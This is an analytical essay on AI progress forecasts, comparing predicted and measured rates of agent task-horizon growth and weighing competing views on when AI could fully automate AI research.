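Some forecasts expected faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, something the scenario expected two years after its publication would take two years and eight months. The result depends on the averaging method. The February figure was 58% to 66% when averaged over categories of prediction, but 75% to 84% over individual predictions.

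In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "powerful AI", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research was sceptical in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably can't fully automate AI research, which is a reason to expect powerful AI to arrive later than Anthropic forecast. If it took three times as long as forecast, the slow end of Todd's rule, it would arrive around the end of 2030.

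Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, revised toward slower progress in August 2025, after GPT-5 did not bring the jump that had seemed possible. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, though the data also fit a single jump when o3 came out, followed by the old pace. Greenblatt therefore lowered the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

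Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, the horizon would grow from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to about 15.5 hours by late November 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours implies a doubling every 132 days, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Greenblatt's forecast was too slow, but by much less than most of those in the table.

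Another of Greenblatt's forecasts has held up better. Greenblatt gave agents about a 25% chance of doing one-month tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If the 80% horizon is now a fifth of 27 hours, it has to double about every 82 days to reach one month by then. That is faster than the pace METR measured in November, so Greenblatt's doubts still seem reasonable.

### From 2027 to 2040

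Opinions about AI have often changed faster than measurements of its capability. According to Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said they needed another decade, then described them as a "powerful alien tool" two months later. Benchmark scores changed much less over that period. Wiblin's own expected date for human-level AI moved about a year closer over the first half of 2026. Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research is plausible in 2028, but also sees a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s.

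Patel has changed position more sharply. In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that companies were failing to use AI because it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because the companies were stodgy (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

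Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is at the later end of the range, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. Patel's 2030 date and Erdil's 2040 date differ partly because Patel is forecasting what AI will be able to do, while Erdil is forecasting full automation, which could come later.

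According to Erdil, the main disagreement is over whether the feedback loop in AI research could continue through many tenfold improvements with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. About half of Tadepalli's simulations produce runaway growth, so they don't resolve the disagreement.

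Patel bases the argument on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from a high school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord objects that AI has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of study. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that measurably improve models rather than new theory for its own sake. On this view, working through thousands of well-defined ideas is more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

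The critic Cindy Wu answered that defining a good measure is most of the work, because models learn to exploit a bad one. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also describes a study of models' initial training, which found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in other fields.

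These replies show that AI research has useful measures of success, but not that AI can find the ideas that improve results on those measures. In Epoch AI's October test, models with a measurable goal still fell far short of a human method they hadn't seen. The replies also don't resolve Erdil's doubt about fixed compute, since experiments need chips even when their results are easy to check.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagreed about the steps leading to automated research. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that, before agents could do one-month tasks at 80% reliability, horizons would double about twice as fast as the expected rate of once every 170 days. Kokotajlo gave about 35%. Greenblatt also expected about two more years between that milestone and the full automation of research engineering. Forecasters can therefore agree on METR's trend and still differ by years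 on when AI will do the research.

### Do the underestimates justify bolder forecasts?

All seven forecasts in Todd's table were too low. If each had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, this would happen once in 128 times. But progress in AI sped up in 2024, and that could have made all seven too low together. When errors share a cause, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts they are worth:

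independent forecasts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.8, seven forecasts provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but the table is much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than seven independent misses would be.

Todd attributes the errors partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend would last, which led Todd to place many forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly test scores can climb. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% is the same size step as going from 2% to 4%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

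METR's 3.6-month doubling time already reflects the faster growth that earlier forecasts missed, so a forecaster who starts from it and adds a further allowance for past underestimates would count the same evidence twice. That error compounds over four years. Greenblatt's expected doubling time was about 29% longer than the one that followed. Shortening 3.6 months in the same proportion gives 2.8 months and makes the projected horizon at the end of 2030 about 15 times as long.

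The record better supports wider ranges. Todd gave a 7% chance to a mathematical result that arrived more than a year early, and Cotra's January forecast implied a chance of less than 1% for a figure that became Cotra's central guess within two months. Forecasters have been overconfident even when their central estimates were reasonable. The range for 2030 should widen in both directions, because the most likely causes of a slowdown, such as slower compute growth after 2028, had not yet taken effect in the 18 months that Todd scored.
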